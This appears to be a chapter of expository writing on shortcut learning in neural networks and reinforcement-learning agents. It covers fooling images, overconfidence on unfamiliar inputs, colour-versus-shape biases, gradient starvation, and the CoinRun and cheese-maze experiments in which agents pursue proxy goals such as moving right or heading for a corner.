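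With only two labels, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between their scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 20 gives 99.9999998%, which leaves the other label about one chance in 500 million. Adding more labels lowers the probability for a given gap. With nine other labels, a lead of 2 over each gives only 45%, but a lead of 20 still gives near certainty.

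Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for meaningless pictures that a neural network would label with high confidence. Their program altered pictures at random and kept an altered picture whenever the network's confidence in some label was higher than for any earlier picture. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced pictures for every digit that looked like static to a person but were labelled with at least 99.99% confidence.

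The researchers expected a larger network, with 1,000 labels and 1.3 million training photographs, to be harder to fool, and to some extent it was. When the program altered individual pixels, the network's median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 rounds, though for 45 of the labels the program produced static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. When the program evolved regular patterns instead, the median reached 88%, about as high as for natural photographs. Many of the patterns contained a feature of the object named by the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange and the blue of water.

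Nguyen and colleagues' explanation connects this with shortcuts. A classifier learns where the borders between its classes run, and the region on one side of a border can be vastly larger than the part where the examples lie. Red stitching separates baseballs from the other 999 classes, so a picture of nothing but stitching can fall deep inside the baseball region. The learned class of baseballs therefore includes many pictures that nobody would call a baseball.

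Labelling such pictures as fakes and retraining lowered the larger network's median confidence from 88% to 12%, but the digit network was still as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining.

### Confidence far from the training data

The fooling pictures were found by a search, so they might be rare. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that, for a large family of networks, one should expect high confidence in almost any direction, far enough from the training data.

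A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions with flat borders, each with its own V and a. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. After a finite number of crossings it must enter a last region and stay there. From then on, the gap between labels k and l is

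α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l),

where v_k and v_l are the rows of V for the two labels. The second part is fixed and the first grows in proportion to α. Unless two labels tie exactly, the gap between the leading label and every other one grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%.

If there are two labels, the constants cancel out, and an input with a gap of 2 is already in its last region, the classifier is 88% confident. Multiplying every number in the input by ten raises the gap to 20 and makes the classifier almost certain, although the input is no more typical of the class than before. In a real network the constants rarely cancel and scaling the input may still move it into other regions, so a tenfold input will not give exactly a tenfold gap, but confidence still approaches 100% as the input is scaled up further.

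A pixel has a maximum brightness, so images can't be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues say the theorem does not apply to them directly. In a related test, they scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit network and between 8 and 28 for three other networks. The scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when Hein and colleagues forced the values back into the permitted range, the networks still gave at least 98.7% of them more than 95% confidence.

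The flaw is specific to this kind of network. Hein and colleagues also show that when a classifier scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, all the scores shrink as the input gets farther from those examples, and the probabilities even out.

### Why confidence often falls instead

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' predictions generally move closer to a constant as inputs become less like the training data, and that strange pictures usually do not produce confident errors. On eight datasets, seven of pictures and one of text, they compared predictions on ordinary test data with predictions on shifted data, such as blurred faces, or sketches for a network trained on photographs. They measured the size of the shift by how easily a separate, simple model could tell the new data from the training data.

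The constant is roughly the best prediction a network could make without using the image. For a classifier, this means giving each label a probability equal to its share of the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes.

Kang and colleagues trace this to the network's later layers. Each layer multiplies the features it receives by its weights and adds constants called biases. The weights respond strongly to the few combinations of features that mattered in training, and unfamiliar pictures mostly produce other combinations. The signal therefore weakens from layer to layer until the output depends on little besides the biases, which encode something close to the constant answer. If the signal shrinks to a tenth and the biases favour neither label, a gap of 2 between the labels' scores becomes 0.2, and the confidence drops from 88% to 55%.

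This is consistent with the theorem. Hein and colleagues increase the size of an input without changing its direction, which eventually strengthens the signal. A sketch has pixels of ordinary brightness, but they form a different pattern, and the weights respond to it only weakly. Nguyen and colleagues' search selected the rare patterns that produce a strong response. Kang and colleagues found the same exception when they altered digits to mislead a network. The features became larger, and the predictions moved away from the constant.

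Both effects appear in Hein and colleagues' own measurements of a network trained on handwritten digits:

| Pictures | Average confidence in the leading digit |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% |
| Clothing | 65.4% |
| Photographs in grey | 49.2% |
| Random noise | 46.3% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% |

An image classifier's confidence falls as images become less like its training data, unless someone deliberately searches for images that fool it. Even without such a search, confidence remains much too high. A classifier that can't distinguish between the ten digits should have 10% confidence in each, but one digit classifier had 46% confidence in its answer on pure noise.

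Kang and colleagues found another exception that matters more for shortcuts. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when they blurred the faces, but it predicted higher and higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, a shortcut can cancel the drift, because a new picture with plenty of the proxy feature gives the network a strong signal. A husky in the snow would be such a picture for the wolf classifier. Falling confidence may help flag pictures that resemble nothing in training, but it is unlikely to flag those that pair a familiar feature with an object from another category.

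Whether the drift makes a system cautious depends on what the system predicts. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten classes in which a correct label scored 1, a wrong label scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. One network predicted the reward for each choice, much as a critic does. Its prediction for each label drifts toward the average reward for picking that label blindly, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than abstaining. As the pictures got noisier, this network abstained more and more. An ordinary classifier, trained without any pictures for which abstaining was the right answer, kept choosing labels.

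The network became cautious because of the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong label had been less than one ninth of a point, a blind guess would have scored above zero on average, and the same drift would have led the network to guess. Kang and colleagues studied single decisions and left agents that act over many steps to later work. Such an agent may not have a cautious option to drift towards. The mouse, for example, has four moves, none of which amounts to abstaining.

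## Whether agents extend a category by colour or by shape

Langosco and colleagues report that when the mouse had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding trials where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They took this to mean that the agent generalises by colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and ran them through more than 10 million episodes to test that interpretation. They got the same result at first, but it changed when they varied the colour of the line or retrained with a different random seed.

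### What the mouse could see

Part of the problem was the low resolution of the agent's picture. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide, and a thin diagonal line can disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the lines disappeared about half the time and the gems about 20% of the time. If the red line is missing from the picture and the mouse goes to the gem, we can't infer whether it prefers colour or shape.

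Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours, because the original gem and line were slightly different yellows and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. Training an agent now took 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours.

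The researchers then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the selection of training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. To allow for the 20% rate of accidental contact, they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference and still navigated well. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now chose the line, while others still went to the gem, as an agent that seeks yellow objects should. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer navigate.

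### Detection through one colour channel

The mouse's picture has separate channels for red, green and blue, but none for yellow. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and a low value in the blue one, so a mouse can find a yellow line through red alone, through green alone, or through both. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
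|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent that relies on the red channel can't detect the green line, so it goes to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line relied on the green channel. But the gem is just as bright as the line in that channel, so something else, possibly the shape, must also have led these agents to choose the line.

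The first experiments used textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels. The researchers suspected that this unevenness made the results for red and green lines so different. When they trained and tested 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the two results became much more alike. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect of agents that use both channels. Training gave them no reason to favour either channel.

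If the channel explanation is right, an agent that relies on the green channel should choose both a green line and a yellow gem over a red line, because it can't detect the red line. The two preferences were correlated, with one accounting for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56), but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger correlation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to seek lines and, less strongly, green.

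Another experiment is harder to reconcile with their explanation. They trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, which is visible only in the red channel, then offered them a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, but the agents still split roughly evenly between them. The researchers have no explanation for this.

Whether the agents appear to prefer colour therefore depends on which colours are tested. A person would say that a red line and a green line both have the wrong colour, but in the network's input each shares one channel with the yellow line. Tests with only red lines would suggest that the agents go by colour, while tests with only green lines would suggest that many of them go by shape. The answer also varies from one trained agent to another.

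Ramanauskas and Şimşek concede that their small mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn anything general about shape, and that the colours of real objects are rarely confined to one or two channels.

### Rare agents

To look for unusual behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Two others seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they did not prefer the white line from their training to a yellow one. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines had single-channel colours.

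A search through this many results will find some oddities by chance. For example, one agent's preferences among three colours were circular, which the researchers dismiss as almost certainly a statistical artefact. The strong preferences are more convincing because each is based on 1,000 mazes.

If one training run in 500 produces a certain behaviour, a developer who trains ten agents has only about a 2% chance of seeing it. A developer who trains a single agent could also get the unusual one and have no others to compare it with.

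### Agents that learned words

A child who learns a new name for an object tends to apply it to other things with the same shape, rather than the same colour, size or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) adapted the original 1988 experiment on this bias for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

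The agent moved around a simulated three-dimensional room containing two objects and received a one-word instruction. It earned 10 points for bumping into the object that matched the word and lost 10 for bumping into the other. Some words named colours, and others named shapes, such as "pencil", which could refer to a pencil of any colour.

A few words were deliberately ambiguous. "Dax", for example, always referred to a black pencil, and the agent saw no other black objects or pencils in training. In the test, the agent was given the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Its choice depended on the other words it had learned. An agent that had also learned eight colour words chose by colour, and so did one that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words. An agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape.

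Hill and colleagues suggest that colour won in the balanced case because the agent receives it directly as red, green and blue values, but has to work out shape. Colour is then the quicker route to reward unless training favours shape. (Design details matter here too: in the mazes of Brown and Young, shape tended to outweigh colour.)

We can't tell from the experiment exactly what produced the shape bias, because the third agent had both more shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues also plotted only the best five of 16 training runs, so we can learn little from their results about variation between seeds.

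### Architecture or training data

Image classifiers seemed to show the opposite preference. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave it a picture of an unfamiliar object and two matches, one with the same shape and one with the same colour, and recorded which match was closer in the network's internal features. The network matched by shape 68% of the time on photographs from psychology experiments and 97% of the time on pictures the researchers found online.

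This shape bias also varied with the random seed. Across 15 networks with nearly identical accuracy on ImageNet, it averaged 63% on the psychology photographs, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and accuracy did not predict which networks had the stronger bias. Ritter and colleagues advise caution when building a fruit classifier on such a network, since colour often matters more than shape for fruit.

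Both teams used convolutional networks, so this type of architecture doesn't by itself determine whether the preference is for colour or shape. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because far more ImageNet categories depend on shape than on colour. Ritter and colleagues think the data and the architecture both contribute.

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, tested the effect of training data directly by training small networks on artificial objects and choosing which feature determined an object's name. Before training, their convolutional network matched new objects by shape 38% of the time, by colour 42% and by texture 20%. After training on six examples of each of eight categories defined by shape, 48 pictures in all, it matched by shape 75% of the time. Training on categories defined by colour produced a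 colour bias, and took fewer examples.

The data therefore determined the direction of the bias, although colour was easier for the network to learn. The way the pictures were encoded also affected the bias. When Feinman and Lake drew texture directly onto the coloured shapes, even an untrained network favoured shape, so they put texture in a separate fourth channel.

There is a similar debate about texture. The view that image networks mostly ignore shape is based in large part on a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and others, who combined the shape of one object with the surface of another and found that networks usually classified the images by surface. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture also covered the background and contained pieces of outline. The people tested for comparison answered by clicking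 on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. These are the shares of their original accuracy that people and two versions of the same network, ResNet-50, kept:

| Change to the picture | People | Standard training | Newer training |
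|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled in a 3-by-3 grid | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Shuffled in a 6-by-6 grid | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour removed | 99.9% | 92% | 95% |

The researchers conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, rather than on texture. However, the rows should not be compared too closely, because by the researchers' measures the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle removed more than 80% of the shape information. Comparing the columns is safer, and they show that a new training recipe made the same architecture much less dependent on local shape. Some other architectures still kept less than 25% of their accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle, even with modern training.

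The subject of the pictures also made a difference. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different kinds of images, the networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images had the strongest dependence on texture. The texture result makes sense, since a field or a residential area has a characteristic texture but no fixed outline. Architecture may still matter, but it does not alone determine which feature a network will use.

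### New names in vision-language models

Vision-language models can learn a new category from a few examples in a prompt, without further training. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested three such models with invented names. A model might learn that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", then have to name a yellow cube. Overall, the models relied on shape more than colour, and in the naming tasks this bias was stronger with pictures than with written descriptions.

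With written descriptions, the models relied more on shape when the description mentioned shape before colour than when it mentioned colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first property as the more important one, as people sometimes do in conversation. The size of these effects, and sometimes their direction, varied between models and tasks.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested how far models extend a new name. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, they gave invented names to 90 objects and altered each one in up to 20 steps, for example by bending its shape or removing parts. Five models and 30 people then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the altered object could have the same name as the original. Changes to shape and parts lowered the ratings of both people and models, while changes to colour barely affected the ratings of four of the five models.

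The models applied the names more broadly than people did. The average human rating was below 3 after ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, but most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. Some of this may be a general tendency to agree, since one model gave a rating of 6 to 30% of pairs of entirely different objects. The five models included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were well behind the best systems of 2026, so stronger models may make this error less often.

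### How reliable a feature is and how easy it is to extract

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that influence which features a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the yellow-line mazes, colour and shape are equally predictive because both always accompany the reward. Colour is more available, because one bright pixel can be enough to reveal it, while recognising a diagonal line means comparing several pixels.

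An untrained network can give some indication of which feature it will represent best after training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture, and tested how well a simple readout could recover each feature from a network's upper layers. Before training, colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture. In some layers, the less well represented feature was harder to recover than before training.

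A network can rely more on an easy feature even when it is less reliable than a hard one, an example of what researchers call simplicity bias. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of ones and zeros containing two features. A single layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one depended on how several digits combined. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature gave the right answer only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the hard one.

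Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues work out how the two properties trade off. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and feature i has a noisy value with mean μᵢy and standard deviation 1. The sign of that value gives the right class with probability Φ(μᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a larger μᵢ means a more predictive feature. Multiplying the feature by aᵢ before it enters the network makes it more available without adding any information. For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and with some approximations, they show that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

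aᵢμᵢ.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of 0.84. The less reliable feature therefore dominates once its signal is more than about 1.5 times as strong (1.28/0.84). A linear network does not have this bias towards the more available feature.

The figure of 1.5 applies only to this idealised network. The researchers' experiments with ordinary networks confirmed the general tendency, but some used much larger differences in signal strength. In one, the less reliable feature was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong. The bias towards that feature grew with the number of layers.

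In pictures, a feature can be more available because it is larger. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was more reliable. They also trained networks to classify birds against backgrounds of land or water. The background influenced the networks more than its reliability justified, and shrinking it or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their type. This may help explain the cow on the beach, since grass often covers more of a photograph than the cow does.

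A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the true label are not completely independent in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), measured availability rose as this correlation increased. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another one.

### How one learned feature suppresses another

A network could learn both colour and shape, but learning one can slow or stop the learning of the other. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace this to the way classifiers learn from their errors. With the usual training objective, cross-entropy, an example's influence on the network is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With two labels, 1 − p is 0.5 when their scores are equal, but only about 0.007 when the correct label's score is 5 higher. If the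 network learns colour quickly and colour alone produces that gap of 5, the example keeps about one seventy-fifth of its original influence, so the network can learn little more from it about shape, even if shape is just as useful as colour.

Pezeshki and colleagues define gradient starvation as occurring when making one feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to another. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. They illustrate it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can predict all the moves by following the arrows, and once it does, it learns nothing more about chess from the book.

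In one experiment, a network had to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The digits were red or green, and colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test pictures right, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. When the researchers penalised the network for large output scores, which keeps colour from dominating so completely, it learned the digits' shapes as well as their colour, and its accuracy rose to 68.4%.

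A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could be right at most 75% of the time, and colour was the better guide in training. The result therefore does not show agents learning an easy feature in place of a more reliable one. The researchers also used test pictures to choose their settings, which a developer facing an unknown change could not do.

The same pattern appeared in photographs of celebrities, where the task was to distinguish blond hair from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. An ordinary network was 94.6% accurate on average but only 40.4% accurate for blond men, so it under-extended the category "blond". A version of the same penalty raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell to 91.6%. The training pictures therefore contained enough information to classify most blond men correctly, but ordinary training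 made poor use of it.

Gradient starvation can also be useful. If new data resemble the training data, ignoring weaker features may keep a network from learning accidental details.

The proof covers classifiers trained with cross-entropy, not agents trained by reward, although Brown and Young report effects in their maze agents that are consistent with it. There is also reason to expect something similar in the mouse. Once the mouse reliably reaches the yellow line and the critic predicts that it will, the return barely differs from the critic's estimate, so if the mouse has already learned to find the line through one colour channel, further mazes with yellow lines will do little to teach it the shape.

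## Agents that learn a place or direction instead of an object

The yellow gem and the red line each shared a visible feature with the object from training. An agent can also learn a target unrelated to the object's appearance. If the rewarded object is always in the same place, the agent can earn full reward by going to that place without detecting the object.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps through a level seen from the side. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles in between, some of which move, kill the character on contact. Only the coin gives a reward. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

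A program generates the levels, which vary widely in difficulty, so an agent has to learn general skills in running, jumping and dodging. With enough levels and training time, agents learn to play almost perfectly. But in every level, the agent has to reach the right-hand end to get the coin.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) show an agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind it.

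In slides about the experiment, Langosco and colleagues give an example of a capability failure, in which the agent loses its skill after the contrast of its picture is changed. Moving the coin leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, and the agent keeps its skill at running and jumping.

The designer's intention is clearer here than in the yellow-line mazes, because the game rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is. Still, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin when training never separated it from the end of the level. They reply that this ambiguity makes the problem hard. Because of it, we also can't use the experiment to estimate how often such failures happen when nobody sets them up. Shah and colleagues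 say the same of many of their own examples, which they designed to produce the failure.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs to the right will often bump into a coin on the way, so collecting the coin does not by itself show that the agent was seeking it. Armstrong and colleagues' agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that switched at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%.

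With that many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance. But the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava and got stuck less often, so it would have passed more coins even if it ignored them. Armstrong and colleagues think this probably explains the difference, and when they watched the agent play, it ran past the coin.

Making the coin invisible to the same agent is a better comparison because the agent's skill doesn't change. Shah and colleagues did this in their replication, which used a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. The average reward was nearly the same whether or not the agents could see the coin, so they were probably collecting it by accident.

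Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent would miss it by chance. Even their worst agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline. The coin may therefore have influenced them somewhat, although they still ran past it in many levels. Shah and colleagues' agents can fairly be said to ignore the coin, but that description may be slightly too strong for Langosco and colleagues' agents.

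### How few moved coins are enough

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. They separately counted levels in which the agent reached the end without the coin and levels in which it died or got stuck. With the coin moved in only 2% of training levels, the number of levels in which the agent reached the end without it fell to about a third. But the agent died or got stuck more often, so the increase in coins collected was smaller than that drop.

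Running to the end probably failed to earn the reward in fewer than 2% of training levels. If an agent that only runs right collects about half of all moved coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' program did, it would have missed the reward in only about one training level in a hundred. That is near the lower end of the range that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in their grid-worlds.

Episode length may help explain why so few levels were enough, though this explanation is untested. In one of Langosco and colleagues' test episodes, the agent reached the end wall after about 35 steps. An agent that misses the coin can keep jumping at the wall until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. One such episode therefore provides as much experience as nearly 30 ordinary ones, all of it without reward.

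Shah and colleagues moved the coin a shorter distance but in many more levels, placing it anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training. The trained agents then handled coins anywhere in the level. Running right would still have been useful in nearly every training level, because most of the coins were near the end. But an agent that ignored the coin would sometimes have missed it, and this was enough to teach a category that extended to coins near the start.

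Both remedies depend on a designer who suspects that position matters. Someone who did not would have no reason to move the coin rather than, say, change its colour. (Regret-based training tries to find such levels automatically, by looking for those in which the agent earns much less than it could.)

### What the critic had learned

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's critic had learned to value the coin even though the actor ran past it. They compared the critic's estimates of the return for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, but the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere.

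The end is a good place to expect reward in the training levels, mainly because there are no more obstacles to survive. Take a reward of 10, the discount factor of 0.999 and a coin 35 steps away. If the agent is certain to get there, the return is

10 × 0.999³⁵ ≈ 9.7,

which is hardly less than the value of standing next to the coin. If the obstacles on the way kill the character one time in five, the expected return drops to about 7.7. A critic can therefore predict much of the return by recognising how much danger is left, and the end wall is a reliable sign that there is none.

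The critic's value estimate can be badly wrong in a test level. An agent that has run past the coin and is jumping at the wall will get no reward unless it turns back, but the critic still gives that spot a high value because the wall always had a coin beside it in training.

Langosco and colleagues also mapped the pixels to which the critic's estimate was most sensitive. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which stood out only sometimes. They also highlighted enemies and saws. From the maps alone, the researchers could not rule out that the coin mattered a little. The comparison of images with and without a coin is better evidence because it changes the coin directly.

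An earlier study of a CoinRun agent seemed to show that the network valued the coin. The coin and the end of the level appear together in the ordinary levels that study used, and this helps explain the result. When researchers later tested the same published network with the coin moved, it ran to the end of the level, as their own agent did.

### Walking through the wall

The agent runs past the coin, so "go to the coin" is not a good description of its goal. At least two other descriptions remain possible. The agent might be heading for the end wall, as the critic's estimates would suggest, or it might just be moving right. If the wall is solid, both goals produce the same behaviour, with the agent ending up at the wall.

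Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. The hypotheses then predict the following:

| Supposed goal | Ordinary level | Coin moved | Coin moved and wall permeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Go to the wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Passes through the wall |

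The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving past that point. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

"Move right" is still a hypothesis. It fits the behaviour observed so far better than "go to the wall" because the agent passed through the wall in a level where the two predict different behaviour. Other descriptions, such as "move away from the starting point", would also predict this result. Starting the character in the middle of a level might distinguish "move right" from "move away from the starting point", provided that the agent could still navigate.

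Koch and colleagues count a description as a goal only if it is useful for predicting what the system does. This excludes the trivial goal of doing whatever the policy does, which would fit every observation but couldn't help anyone predict what happens at a permeable wall.

### Why one agent can hold two proxies

Training gives the actor and the critic different tasks. To predict the return, the critic must recognise how far the agent has come and what dangers remain. The actor only has to choose a good move. In CoinRun, some form of moving right is usually a good move whether the coin is near or far, so the actor can follow this rule without information about where the level ends.

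The actor's and critic's rules never conflict in training, because moving right brings the agent closer to the wall and the level ends as soon as the agent touches the coin. The agent never experiences what happens beyond the wall, so the actor gets no training signal to stop there. After training, the actor no longer uses the critic's estimates, and nothing corrects a disagreement between them.

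Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line to show how the information an actor needs differs from what a critic needs. The actor can reduce every situation to one of two cases, accept or reject. The critic also needs to know how many parts are left, because the reward still to come depends on it.

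They measured what happens when the actor and critic each have their own image-processing layers, in agents trained on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun and the mazes. The measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. These are the changes compared with an agent whose actor and critic share those layers:

| What the network's internal features reveal | Actor | Critic |
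|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |

The critic therefore kept more information about the particular level, and the actor kept more about actions. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar account, using two levels of another Procgen game. A critic may need details such as the background to predict the return accurately, even though they don't affect the best move.

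The actor and critic in Langosco and colleagues' agent shared layers, so these measurements don't directly explain its behaviour at the wall. But the measurements make the disagreement less surprising. The actor and critic receive the same features from the shared layers, but each has its own later layers and can use those features differently. Garcin and colleagues argue that one shared set of features will generally not be ideal for both.

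A developer therefore can't verify an agent's goal by inspecting the critic alone. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor might pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. In CoinRun, both were wrong, and correcting only the critic after training would not have changed the agent's moves.

### The cheese in the corner

The same kind of error occurs in mazes. Using an idea from the researcher Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

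Koch and colleagues suggest that training favours such rules because they are simple in terms of actions, and they explain CoinRun the same way. The explanation seems more convincing there, since the agent can mostly keep moving right. A path to the top right corner of a maze may lead left or down for long stretches, so the mouse had to learn to find a place, which is not obviously simpler than finding a piece of cheese.

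The variety of training mazes also matters. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. In training, its goal was always at the top right, and the lava it had to avoid never moved. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. The thesis presents this as goal misgeneralization, but it looks more like a loss of skill, because an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing a goal. The mouse, which had trained on many different mazes, could still find its way to the corner.

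Langosco and colleagues then enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, from size 1 to size 16. The mouse became more likely to find cheese elsewhere in the maze as the region grew. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined 15 of these trained networks. For these networks, a region of size n is the top right n-by-n squares. The networks with sizes 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 squares.

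The network trained with a 5-by-5 region, which covers only 4% of the largest mazes, behaved less consistently. To find out what the mouse had learned, Mini and colleagues looked for mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had such a fork and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

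Neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes this mouse well. Mini and colleagues tried to predict its choices from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight line from the fork to the cheese. Shorter distances made the mouse more likely to get the cheese. Using all three, they predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese.

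The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful of the three. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The mouse's category extended beyond the region where training had placed the cheese, but the mouse was less likely to treat cheese as a target the farther it was from that region.

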